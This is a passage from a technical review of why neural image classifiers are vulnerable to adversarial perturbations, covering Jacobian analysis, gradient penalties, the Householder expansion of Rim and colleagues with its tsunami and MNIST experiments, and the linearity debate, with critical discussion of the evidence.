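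So the theorem's main assumption is roughly true of adversarially trained networks. It is less accurate for ordinary networks, whose vulnerability needs explaining. For ordinary networks, the measured alignment is better evidence than the theorem.

### Why one gradient step can miss the leading direction

A single gradient step uses one backward pass, J(x)ᵀu, with a logit direction u that comes from the loss. If uᵢ is the output direction that belongs to vᵢ, the step is

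J(x)ᵀu = σ₁⟨u₁, u⟩v₁ + σ₂⟨u₂, u⟩v₂ + ….

It points close to v₁ only if the first term dominates. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) states the same condition for networks that approximate solutions of differential equations. A large σ₁ isn't enough if the loss produces a u that has only a very small component along u₁.

Suppose σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 4, and u has a component of 0.2 along u₁ and 0.98 along u₂. The gradient is then 2v₁ + 3.92v₂, and its cosine with v₁ is 0.45. A perturbation of length 1 in this direction moves the logits by 5.8. One more round of the power method raises the cosine to 0.95 and the movement to 9.6, close to the maximum of 10.

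Roth and colleagues use this to explain why training on single-step attacks, or penalizing the gradient of the loss, gives too little protection against iterative attacks. But the direction that changes the logits most doesn't necessarily change the predicted class. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) draws a similar distinction for models that predict brain activity from images. The leading singular vector maximizes the total change in the response, whereas an attack on one measured location maximizes the change in a single output. For a classifier inside one linear region, the shortest way to change the prediction from class c to class k is along the gradient of fₖ − f_c, which an attack can compute in one backward pass without finding v₁. An iterative attack can still do better by switching to an easier wrong class, or by following the gradient as it changes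 from region to region.

The evidence on gradient penalties is also more favourable than this explanation suggests. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences, including gradient penalties, single-step adversarial training and PGD training. All gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, even when PGD was the attack. Across the training methods, the average gradient norm almost determined vulnerability. However, the attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the 8/255 in the other experiments, and a linear approximation is more accurate for smaller perturbations.

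Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the success of a gradient penalty depends heavily on the activation function. On ImageNet-1k, a large set of photographs, vision transformers with smooth activations trained with the penalty reached 52% accuracy under attack. The best three-step PGD training reached 56%, but the penalty used only 60% as much compute. ReLU networks did much worse with the same kind of penalty.

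This may be because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump as soon as a unit switches state, so a penalty can flatten the network at a training image and leave it steep a short distance away. Misalignment between the gradient and v₁ is a less likely explanation, because the loss determines u in smooth networks too.

### Penalizing the Jacobian

Gradient penalties predate research on adversarial examples. In 1991 Drucker and LeCun proposed double backpropagation, which penalizes the gradient of the loss to improve accuracy on new data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, to first order, training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images adds ε/2 times a norm of this gradient to the loss. The norm is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack.

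Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalized the squared Frobenius norm of the whole Jacobian, σ₁² + σ₂² + …. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, so they estimated it by picking a random unit vector u in the space of logits and computing J(x)ᵀu in a single pass. The squared length of J(x)ᵀu, multiplied by the number of classes, equals the squared Frobenius norm on average. Models trained with one random vector per image were nearly identical to those trained with the exact value.

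On MNIST, the penalty reduced the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1, and test accuracy was 99.0% with it and 98.9% without it. The network also became more robust to random noise, PGD and the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights, which does not depend on activation patterns, reduced the norm to 4.6. So a penalty on the weights alone can make the Jacobian much smaller on an easy task, although Yoshida and Miyato's penalty barely did so on CIFAR-10.

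Roth and colleagues expected penalizing the Frobenius norm to work less well against ℓ2 attacks than penalizing σ₁, because it also penalizes directions that the strongest attack doesn't use, but they didn't test this. The difference can't be very large for a classifier with few classes, since with 10 logits the Frobenius norm is at most √10 ≈ 3.2 times σ₁.

Later variants penalize other norms. Tsyganov and colleagues penalize the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which limits how fast any single logit can change. They report better generalization in image classification than with the two earlier Jacobian penalties, but they measured it on unperturbed images. For each layer, *DREG* (2026) multiplies the squared weights entering each unit by the squared slope of the unit's activation function at the current input, then penalizes the sum. In a ReLU network the slope is 1 or 0, so this penalizes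 only the weights entering units that are on.

### Gradients that grow with image size

Penalties can shrink the Jacobian. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues partly explain why it is large without them, starting from the standard way of choosing random initial weights.

To first order, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, because the attacker can match the sign of every entry so that all the contributions add up. Engineers give a unit with d inputs initial weights of variance 1/d, which keeps its output about the same size as d grows. A typical weight is then about 1/√d in size, and the gradient has d such entries, so its ℓ1 norm is about d × 1/√d = √d. The norm would stay constant only if the weights shrank like 1/d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to d, without accounting for the fact that weights usually shrink as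 d grows.

For a deep ReLU network, the derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is on, and zero otherwise. When the sum is squared, the cross-terms between different paths average to zero because the weights are uncorrelated and have mean zero. In a network with d input pixels and one hidden layer of n units, n paths connect a pixel to a logit. The standard initialization for ReLU networks gives the weights in the two layers variances of 2/d and 2/n, so the squared product along a path averages 4/(dn). Half of the paths are active, so the mean squared derivative is n × ½ × 4/(dn) = 2/d, which doesn't depend on the width n.

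The same cancellation occurs with more layers. Each derivative is typically proportional to 1/√d in size, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as √d, whatever the depth and width. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks at initialization, assuming that each ReLU is on half the time, independently of the weights. It doesn't cover residual networks, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller.

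How much the damage grows with the input dimension d depends partly on how the perturbation budget scales. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient doesn't increase with d, so a fixed ℓ2 budget does no more damage to a larger image. But if each pixel may change by the same amount at every resolution, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation grows as √d, and so does the damage.

The proof doesn't cover trained networks, because training changes the weights. To test whether the pattern survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Going from 32 to 256 multiplies d by 64, so the theory predicts that the gradient's ℓ1 norm becomes eight times as large. After ordinary training, the norm grew in proportion to √d and the networks became more vulnerable,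 although their clean accuracy didn't depend on image size.

The enlarged images contain no new information, so a network could average the copied pixels and be as robust as before. Ordinary training didn't produce such a network, but PGD training came close. As the perturbations allowed in training grew, the dependence of vulnerability on d weakened and then disappeared, although accuracy began to fall at about the point where this dependence was nearly gone. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way for 12 classes of ImageNet photographs, shrunk from 256 pixels per side. On these photographs, PGD training worked better at full size than at reduced sizes, so it did more than undo the effect of extra pixels.

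These experiments on size used an attack budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one step in an 8-bit image. They are a good test of the gradient theory but weaker evidence about attacks with the usual budgets.

### What the Jacobian at one input leaves open

If we multiply the weights and biases of the last layer by 10, every singular value of the Jacobian becomes ten times as large, but so does the lead of the highest logit, and no input changes class. The size of the Jacobian therefore doesn't determine how close the decision boundary is. Within one linear region, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary between classes c and k is

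(f_c(x) − fₖ(x)) / ‖∇f_c(x) − ∇fₖ(x)‖₂,

which requires the lead as well as the gradients. Even this formula fails if the boundary is in another region. On the plateau of the two-input network, the Jacobian is zero, yet the answer changes 0.475 away.

The singular values also don't show how training produced them. The √d result explains why gradients start out large, but training changes them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images. They suggest that, away from the training points, networks may return to something like their initial gradients. They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could add a little test accuracy but made the networks much less robust. A theory of random weights can't explain that, because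 it doesn't include the data or what the network learns from them.

J(x) is exact only until a unit switches on or off. Roth and colleagues consider it highly nontrivial to extend their proof past this point, because the effect of a switch depends on the activation pattern at x and on the precise weights and biases. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can adapt to the new Jacobian, whereas the power method at x keeps using the old one.

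## Splitting a network into a fixed map and an input-dependent correction

The fixed map W₃W₂W₁ leaves out the activation pattern, while the Jacobian combines the pattern and the weights in one matrix. Rim, Suri and colleagues (*A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks*, 2024) proposed separating the two with a low-rank Householder expansion. It expresses the output of a ReLU network as the output of the fixed map plus a correction that changes with the input and responds to only a few input directions. They conjecture that adversarial examples come from the correction.

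### ReLU as a projection

The derivation starts from the identity ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, where |z| is the vector z with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Since z and |z| have the same length, some reflection turns one into the other. A Householder reflection is a matrix I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. It reverses the component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. To turn z into |z|, v has to point along z − |z|, which means along the negative entries of z, with zeros everywhere else. Then

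ReLU(z) = ½(z + (I − 2vvᵀ)z) = (I − vvᵀ)z.

So for a given z, applying ReLU is the same as removing the component of z along v. For example, z = (2, −3, −4) has the negative part (0, −3, −4), which has length 5, so v = (0, −0.6, −0.8). The component of z along v is 5, and subtracting 5v leaves (2, 0, 0). If z has no negative entries, v is zero and nothing is removed.

The diagonal matrix of zeros and ones from the first section also turns z into (2, 0, 0), but by deleting the second and third coordinates separately. It removes two dimensions, while I − vvᵀ removes only one. The two matrices give the same result for z but generally not for other vectors.

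### Substituting in every layer

For a network with three layers and no biases, replacing each ReLU with its projection gives

f(x) = W₃(I − v₂v₂ᵀ)W₂(I − v₁v₁ᵀ)W₁x.

Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = (F₀ + Fσ)x, with

F₀ = W₃W₂W₁ and
Fσ = −W₃W₂v₁v₁ᵀW₁ − W₃v₂v₂ᵀW₂W₁ + W₃v₂(v₂ᵀW₂v₁)v₁ᵀW₁.

F₀ is the fixed map from before. Fσ depends on the input, because v₁ and v₂ do.

With L affine layers, there are L − 1 ReLU steps and 2ᴸ⁻¹ terms, and every term except F₀ has rank one. A sum of so many terms could have a high rank, but here it can't. In the last term above, the bracket is just a number, so the term measures the input along W₁ᵀv₁ and writes the result along W₃v₂. Longer products collapse in the same way. Every term in Fσ therefore measures the input along one of the L − 1 directions

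ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ…W_ℓᵀv_ℓ,

so the rank of Fσ is at most L − 1. A perturbation perpendicular to all the ψ_ℓ has no effect on it. Biases add constants to F₀ and Fσ but leave this argument unchanged.

To compute ψ_ℓ, one takes the values that ReLU set to zero in layer ℓ and maps them back to the input space by multiplying by the transposed weight matrices. Johnson and Rim stress that this needs no derivative with respect to the input. The computation is still close to that of an ordinary gradient, because backpropagation multiplies by the same transposed matrices, with the activation pattern applied between them.

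### How the correction can amplify a perturbation

Like any matrix, Fσ has singular values d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … and matching input directions. Rim and colleagues consider a perturbation δ along the first of these directions. Fσ stretches it by d₁, and F₀ can cancel at most ‖F₀‖ of that, so

‖(F₀ + Fσ)δ‖ ≥ (d₁ − ‖F₀‖)‖δ‖.

If ‖F₀‖ is 1 and d₁ is 200, the sum stretches δ at least 199 times, although F₀ alone can't lengthen it.

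To see whether such a gap occurs, they computed both norms for random seven-layer networks, 100 for each setting. The ratio ‖Fσ‖/‖F₀‖ easily reached 200 and tended to grow with layer width. But ratios this large required an unusual weight distribution, with a negative mean and many entries set to zero, which they chose to imitate a trained network. When the mean was zero, the ratio stayed modest.

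### The right value but the wrong gradient

The inequality applies to the matrix F₀ + Fσ with the vectors v held at their values for x, called the frozen map here. Conclusions about the network also require the frozen map to predict how the network responds to small perturbations. Rim and colleagues state that it does so to first order. But the Jacobian is the only matrix that is correct to first order at a given point, and the frozen map generally doesn't equal the Jacobian.

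The two-input network f = h(x₁) + h(x₂) from the section on weight matrices, where h rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 10, is small enough to check by hand. At the input (0.05, 0.02), the calculation goes as follows:

1. The first layer gives z = (0.5, −0.5, 0.2, −0.8). The second and fourth units are off, and the output is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.
2. The negative part of z is (0, −0.5, 0, −0.8), with length 0.943, so v = (0, −0.53, 0, −0.85).
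3. F₀ is the constant 2, as shown earlier.
4. W₂v is 1.38 and vᵀW₁ is (−5.3, −8.5). The linear part of Fσ is minus their product, which is (7.3, 11.7), and its constant part is −1.90.

The terms add up to 2 − 1.90 + 7.3 × 0.05 + 11.7 × 0.02 = 0.70, the correct output. The true gradient, however, is (10, 10), because both coordinates are on the slope of h. A step of (0.008, −0.005) raises the output by 0.03, but the frozen map predicts almost no change. A step of (0.005, 0.008) raises it by 0.13, which the frozen map predicts almost exactly.

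The numbers 5 and 8 come from the two units that are off, whose values are −0.5 and −0.8. The frozen map depends on how negative these values are, whereas the true gradient depends only on the fact that they are negative. Other inputs give better or worse agreement:

| Input | Output (both) | Gradient of the frozen map | True gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.05, 0.05) | 1 | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
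| (0.05, 0.02) | 0.7 | (7.3, 11.7) | (10, 10) |
| (0.05, −0.1) | 0.5 | (1.4, 8.6) | (10, 0) |
| (−0.1, −0.2) | 0 | (3.3, 5.6) | (0, 0) |

Near (0.05, −0.1), the network's output depends only on the first coordinate, but the frozen map's gradient points mostly along the second. At (−0.1, −0.2), all four units are off and the network is constant nearby, yet the frozen map has a sizeable gradient. If h has a slope of 1000 instead of 10, the frozen map at (−0.001, −0.001) has the gradient (600, 600), although the network is constant there too. So a large d₁ doesn't prove that the network is unstable.

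The error arises when a small perturbation changes the values of units that are off. ReLU blocks the whole change, but the projection blocks only the part along v. The two agree if at most one unit per layer is off, but a layer of a real network may have hundreds of units off, in which case ReLU blocks hundreds of dimensions and the projection blocks only one. Rim and colleagues remark that their linearization doesn't preserve the pattern of zeros, which is hard to reconcile with first-order accuracy.

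The expansion is still an exact formula for the output, and the bound on the rank of Fσ is still correct. Experiments would have to show whether the directions ψ_ℓ have anything to do with adversarial perturbations.

### A tsunami forecast

Rim and colleagues tested the expansion on a convolutional network that forecasts tsunamis. The network takes up to eight minutes of ground movement at 60 satellite-navigation stations, a total of 92,160 numbers, and predicts the water height at three gauges over the next six hours. The training data came from 1,300 simulated earthquakes. Because the network doesn't predict classes, they called it unstable if a 0.5% change in the input, measured in relative ℓ2 norm, changed the forecast by more than 10%. A 0.5% change is well within the noise of real measurements.

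PGD found a perturbation of this size that changed the forecast by 36%. The part of this perturbation inside the subspace that the ψ_ℓ span, which has at most 16 dimensions here, changed the forecast by 34% when rescaled to 0.5% of the input. The part outside the subspace, rescaled to the same size, changed it by 8%. (The article's text gives 3% for the outside part, but its figure caption and a poster by Rim and colleagues give 8%.) Moving the input along one singular direction of Fσ, without running PGD, changed the forecast by as much as 29%.

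Ordinary Brownian noise, which drifts like a random walk, also changed the forecast by 24% at a noise level of 5%, and removing the same subspace reduced the change to 3%. In 1,000 samples of each type, Brownian noise and another smooth kind could change the output several times as much as they changed the input, while white noise, which is independent from one moment to the next, had little effect.

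The match between 36% and 34% is impressive for 16 directions out of 92,160, but the PGD result comes from one perturbation of one input, and there was no comparison with other subspaces. The noise results suggest that the network may respond mainly to smooth perturbations. If so, removing almost any set of suitable smooth signals might help, and what remains would be harmless because it resembles white noise, a resemblance Rim and colleagues noticed. Testing against a subspace of smooth signals chosen without the expansion would show whether the activation pattern adds anything.

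The network also used leaky ReLUs, which halve negative values instead of setting them to zero. This makes the projection's error half what it would be with ordinary ReLUs, so the tsunami network is a favourable case for the expansion.

### Seven directions on MNIST

Johnson and Rim applied the expansion to classification in August 2026. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST to 99.48% accuracy and attacked it with AutoAttack at a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.1. A typical digit has an ℓ2 length of about 9.2, so the perturbations could be up to about 0.92 long. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images.

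The expansion allows only affine layers and ReLUs, but the network also contains max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of four neighbouring values. Each maximum was therefore rewritten with ReLUs, using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), which is exact and requires no retraining. The rewritten network has seven ReLU steps, so each image has seven directions ψ_ℓ in the 784-dimensional input space.

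The maximum can be rewritten with ReLUs in more than one way, and the choice affects the expansion. Johnson and Rim give one version for any inputs and a shorter one for inputs that are never negative. Both compute the maximum exactly, but if we delete the ReLUs, the first computes a + b and the second computes b. The same classifier can therefore have two different fixed maps and corrections, whereas its Jacobian doesn't depend on how the network is written.

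The main test removed the seven-dimensional subspace from each adversarial perturbation, and attack success fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing a random seven-dimensional subspace instead lowered it only to 25.42% (the median of five trials). So the attacks' success depends far more on these seven directions than on seven random ones.

They also moved each image directly along plus or minus each ψ_ℓ, using six step sizes of up to three times the AutoAttack budget. This fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. The 7.79% is exactly the sum of the success rates for the six step sizes, which range from 0.44% to 3.03%, so it is correct only if each image is counted once, at the first step size that fools the network. If some images were counted more than once, the true total could be as low as 3.03%. At step sizes within the AutoAttack budget, the directions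 fooled the network on at most 1.08% of images, far below 28.01%.

The results of the two tests are consistent if adversarial perturbations lie mostly in the subspace but rarely along a single ψ_ℓ. Johnson and Rim point out that the ψ_ℓ are not the singular vectors of Fσ, and that they describe where the network is sensitive, not where the nearest decision boundary is. An attack that searches the whole seven-dimensional subspace would be a fairer test of how much damage perturbations within it can do.

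They didn't compute the singular vectors because Fσ is a sum of 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 terms, and they thought this would take too much computation. But one can avoid forming the terms separately by passing each of the seven basis directions through the frozen layers and through the fixed map, then subtracting the second output from the first. This gives a matrix of ten rows and seven columns, whose singular value decomposition takes almost no computation.

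### What better controls would show

A random seven-dimensional subspace is a weak control because it contains on average only 7/784, or 0.9%, of a perturbation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Outperforming this control shows that the seven directions differ from random ones, but not that the theory correctly explains why.

An alternative explanation is that removing part of a perturbation makes it shorter. The tsunami study rescaled its perturbations afterwards, but Johnson and Rim don't describe doing so. When AutoAttack's budget was a quarter smaller, 0.075 instead of 0.1, it succeeded on only 11.08% of images. Removing the seven directions would also make a perturbation a quarter shorter if they contained 44% of its squared length. The loss of length alone could then account for most of the fall to 9.20%. A share of 44% would still be a striking degree of alignment,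 but the removed part wouldn't have to be more harmful, per unit of length, than the part that remained.

The weights could also explain the effect. ψ_ℓ is v_ℓ multiplied by transposed weight matrices, so it tends to align with the directions those matrices amplify most, even when v_ℓ is random. Repeating the test with a random vector in place of each v_ℓ would show how much of the effect the weights produce by themselves.

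The leading input directions of F₀ provide a similar check. F₀ has ten outputs, so its row space, the set of directions it responds to, has at most ten dimensions and is the same for every image. If removing seven of them reduced attack success to about 9%, the input-dependent correction would not be needed to explain the drop. One could also remove the seven directions that belong to a different image. If this reduced attack success just as much, the subspace would be useful but not specific to the input, which would undermine the claim that the instability varies from image to image.

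Removing the leading singular vectors of the true Jacobian would test the opposite possibility, that better directions exist. At most ten directions affect the logits within one linear region, so removing the seven leading singular vectors might reduce attack success well below 9.20%. If so, the expansion would roughly approximate a better tool that takes a similar amount of computation. Otherwise, the ψ_ℓ might describe the network's behaviour beyond the first linear region. Johnson and Rim didn't test this, since they compare the subspace only with random ones.

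### Training without searching for perturbations

Johnson and Rim also used the expansion for training. For each layer, they take the values that ReLU removed and pass them through the remaining layers without the ReLUs, which gives a vector of logits, φ_ℓ. The method multiplies φ_ℓ by a random number between −1 and 1, adds it to the network's logits, and penalizes the network if this moves the prediction away from its original class. It never perturbs an image, so it doesn't need the inner search used in adversarial training.

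They compared the result with PGD training using 3 and 40 steps. All the robust networks were trained for a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.075, and AutoAttack then measured their accuracy in percent:

| Relative ℓ2 budget | Ordinary | Expansion penalty | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.48 | 99.53 | 99.43 | 99.46 |
| 0.010 | 99.17 | 99.27 | 99.19 | 99.20 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
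| 0.050 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.075 | 88.40 | 94.94 | 96.15 | 96.64 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

According to Johnson and Rim, the penalty matches 3-step training up to a budget of 0.020 and 40-step training up to 0.012. They consider this their main result because the method takes no gradients with respect to the input. But a defence can improve accuracy only slightly in this range. At 0.012, the ordinary network still classifies 99.10% of images correctly, compared with 99.20% for the penalty and 99.16% for 40-step training, a difference of at most ten images out of 10,000.

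The larger budgets provide better evidence that the penalty works. At a budget of 0.100, the penalty raises accuracy from 71.47% to 88.47%, about three quarters of the improvement from 40-step training. It also helps against ℓ∞ attacks, but less. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, accuracy is 25.00% for the ordinary network, 70.05% with the penalty and 88.67% with 40-step training. Part of this gap is expected, because an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows perturbations with about three times the ℓ2 norm allowed by the relative budget of 0.1.

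Uninformative gradients don't seem to explain the apparent robustness. If they did, adversarial examples made on another network might work better than direct attacks. At a budget of 0.075, the direct attack was the most effective, reducing accuracy to 94.94%, compared with 97.28% for examples from a second network trained with the penalty and 98.47% for examples from the ordinary network.

One epoch (a pass through the training set) took 12.7 seconds with the penalty and 110.5 seconds with 40-step PGD, which is 8.7 times as long. But 3-step PGD takes about 13.4 seconds per epoch, only slightly longer than the penalty, and gives more robustness at every budget above 0.020 in the table. The penalty method also has extra settings to tune, and the reported network had the highest validation accuracy of 25 random starts. For someone who only wants a robust MNIST classifier, 3-step PGD is probably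 the better choice.

The penalty can work even though the frozen map has the wrong gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, φ₁ is, apart from a bias, the difference between the network's output and the output of its fixed map. The penalty therefore discourages the network from departing from its fixed map in ways that could change the answer, which could make the network less sensitive whether or not attacks use the ψ_ℓ directions. In examples that Johnson and Rim show, the φ_ℓ became about a hundred times smaller after training, which fits this interpretation. The training results therefore support the penalty but are only indirect evidence for the theory behind it.

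All of these experiments used MNIST, and Johnson and Rim don't claim that the results carry over to larger images. They also say that the small differences between methods need to be rechecked with more random starts.

### A singular value decomposition for nonlinear functions

A different line of work puts all the dependence on the input into one nonlinear map and follows it with a fixed matrix. Brown, King and colleagues (2024), in *An SVD-like Decomposition of Bounded-Input Bounded-Output Functions*, proved that a large class of functions can be written as

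f(x) = UΣv(x),

as in the singular value decomposition of a matrix, except that the linear map Vᵀ becomes a nonlinear function v. (A conference version followed in 2025.) The condition is that ‖f(x)‖ ≤ c‖x‖ for some constant c. Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, showed that most common networks, including convolutional networks and transformers with inputs of fixed length, satisfy it on a bounded set of inputs, after subtracting the output at a reference point.

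The function v never sends two inputs to the same point, and it preserves length, so ‖v(x)‖ = ‖x‖. For a function with n inputs and m outputs, the 2026 proof constructs it as

v(x) = (f₁(x)/σ₁, …, f_m(x)/σ_m, a(x)x),

where the number a(x) makes the total length come out right. The matrix Σ multiplies the first m entries by σ₁, …, σ_m and discards the rest, which returns f(x). This works for any σs that are large enough. They are therefore not a unique property of the function, as the singular values of a matrix are. The largest one is an upper bound on ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖, and Brown and colleagues note that it can be too high by a factor of about √m.

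The difficulty for adversarial examples is that v preserves each input's distance from zero but not the distance between two inputs. A linear map that preserves lengths also preserves distances, but a nonlinear one may not. Suppose a function of one number is 0 up to t = 1, rises to 1 by t = 1.001, and stays there. Its output is never larger than its input, so a single σ of 1.1 is enough. The inputs 1 and 1.001 are 0.001 apart, but v sends them to (0, 1) and (0.91, 0.42), which are about 1.1 apart. The function's slope of 1000 between these inputs comes from v and can't be detected from σ.

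Using the clean image x as the reference point can avoid this problem. The decomposition then applies to f(x + δ) − f(x), and the largest σ limits how far any allowed perturbation δ can move the logits. But every image then needs its own decomposition, and choosing a valid σ means finding the most damaging perturbation, which attacks already try to do, or at least finding a reliable upper limit on its effect.

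Neither paper tests the decomposition on adversarial examples. Brown and colleagues checked the 2024 theorem on a few simple functions. The 2026 paper mentions adversarial robustness as a possible application, but its experiments cover visualizing what a network represents, detecting unbalanced training data, and making it harder to infer which examples a network was trained on.

A network's greatest sensitivity is hard to find from data alone. In one check, Brown and colleagues built MNIST classifiers that end in a known matrix and tried to recover its singular values by measuring ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖ separately for each output. The largest ratios among 1,000 test images reached only about 64% of the true values. Using gradient ascent to search for inputs with larger ratios raised this to 97%.

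## Is the network linear or nonlinear between an image and its adversarial example?

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image almost never finds. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Many researchers attributed the pockets to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

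Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, construct a classifier that fits the comparison. It labels a number "positive" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and "negative" otherwise. A randomly chosen real number is irrational with probability one, so the classifier labels it correctly with probability one, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They ask why training would give a deep network such a strange rule.

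A ReLU network can't implement such a rule, because it has a finite Lipschitz constant. If a class has the highest score at some input, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that input, whether or not the class is correct. Adversarial examples therefore fill regions with some width. The open questions are how wide these regions are and how much the network's slope changes between the image and the nearest region.

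The 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues already contained evidence against the nonlinear explanation. Some of the MNIST classifiers they attacked had no hidden layers, so their logits were linear in the input. For a linear classifier with a light penalty on its weights, perturbations with an average standard deviation of 0.062 were enough to cause errors on every training image. For two networks with two hidden layers, the figures were 0.058 and 0.065. Heavier penalties made the linear classifier harder to fool, raising its figure to 0.10 and then 0.14, but its test error also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

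### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Take a linear score w·x with n weights, and change every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = ε·m·n,

where m is the average absolute weight. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is ε however many pixels there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n.

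Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and ε is 0.05. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, the score rises by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784 ≈ 3.9. For an image of 200 × 200 pixels, it rises by 200. If each pixel instead randomly goes up or down by 0.05, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.14 for the smaller image and 1 for the larger one.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks by pointing out that engineers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. A perturbation that fools a linear model should therefore also fool a deep one, and the fast gradient sign method is based on this reasoning. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25, the method produced an error rate of 99.9% on a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% on a deep network.

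They also tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. Its error rate was lower, at 55.4%, and its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network. This kind of nonlinearity seems to help, but when they tried to build deeper models with enough of it to resist attacks, the models did not fit even the training set.

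"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of input space by tracking a deep network's logits on an image of a 4 as the perturbation size ε varied along the gradient-sign direction. The logits looked piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This result is hard to reconcile with tiny pockets, although it comes from one image and one network.

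When a single gradient step produces an adversarial example, it shows that the gradient at the original image is a useful guide to where the network gives wrong answers. It is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because the step only has to end at a point the network misclassifies, and the network's output could change slope many times along the way.

### The objection from dimension

Tanay and Griffin object that the score can also grow with the number of pixels. Suppose a 28 × 28 digit has a score of 10, with the decision boundary at zero and weights of ±0.1 as before. Then ‖w‖₁ = 78.4, and an attack needs ε = 10/78.4 ≈ 0.13 to reach the boundary. If we enlarge the image to 200 × 200 and keep the same distribution of weights and pixel values, ‖w‖₁ and the score both become about 51 times as large, so the attack still needs ε ≈ 0.13.

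They tested this on MNIST by training one linear support vector machine at each image size to distinguish 3s from 7s, with a little noise added to every pixel. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool them on 99% of the test digits, the perturbations needed an ℓ2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Dividing by the image's side length in pixels gives the typical change per pixel, which was 0.16 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones. So the change needed per pixel stayed almost the same even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

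The objection is correct for enlarged digits because each new pixel carries the same information about the class as its neighbours. It would be wrong if the weights were mostly unrelated to the image, because the terms of w·x would then partly cancel and the score would grow only as √n. With the same weights and typical pixel values of 0.5, the score would be about 1.4 for the small image and 10 for the large one, so the necessary ε would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025.

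Deep networks can behave more like this second case. The convolutional networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, described earlier, became more vulnerable on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Dimension therefore matters, but how much depends on what training does with the extra pixels.

Linearity isn't sufficient for adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier on 100 × 100 pixel images whose left half was noise and whose right half was either entirely black or entirely white. The classifier learned weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. Moving a black image to the decision boundary requires turning its whole right half mid-grey, a change anyone can see. The formula ε‖w‖₁ applies here too, but the ε needed to reach the boundary is 0.5.

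Their last objection concerns the size and appearance of the perturbations. Fooling a linear classifier on MNIST takes visible changes, which resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. GoogLeNet's classification changed after a step of 0.007 that looks like noise. An explanation that applies equally to both models doesn't account for this difference. They go on to propose that the decision boundary is tilted relative to the data, as discussed in a later section.

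### Counting the linear pieces

If a network were exactly linear between an image and its adversarial example, both would be in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an exact way to check this along the straight line between two inputs.

Along such a line, the value of each unit in the first layer before the ReLU changes at a constant rate. If a unit starts at q and ends at r, and these have opposite signs, it crosses zero at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way. The method works through the network as follows:

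1. Compute the crossing points for all units in the first layer and cut the line there.
2. Within each piece, the output of the first layer is affine, so the inputs to the second layer also change at a constant rate. Compute that layer's crossing points and cut again.
3. Continue to the last layer. The network is affine on each of the remaining pieces, and its gradient there is constant.

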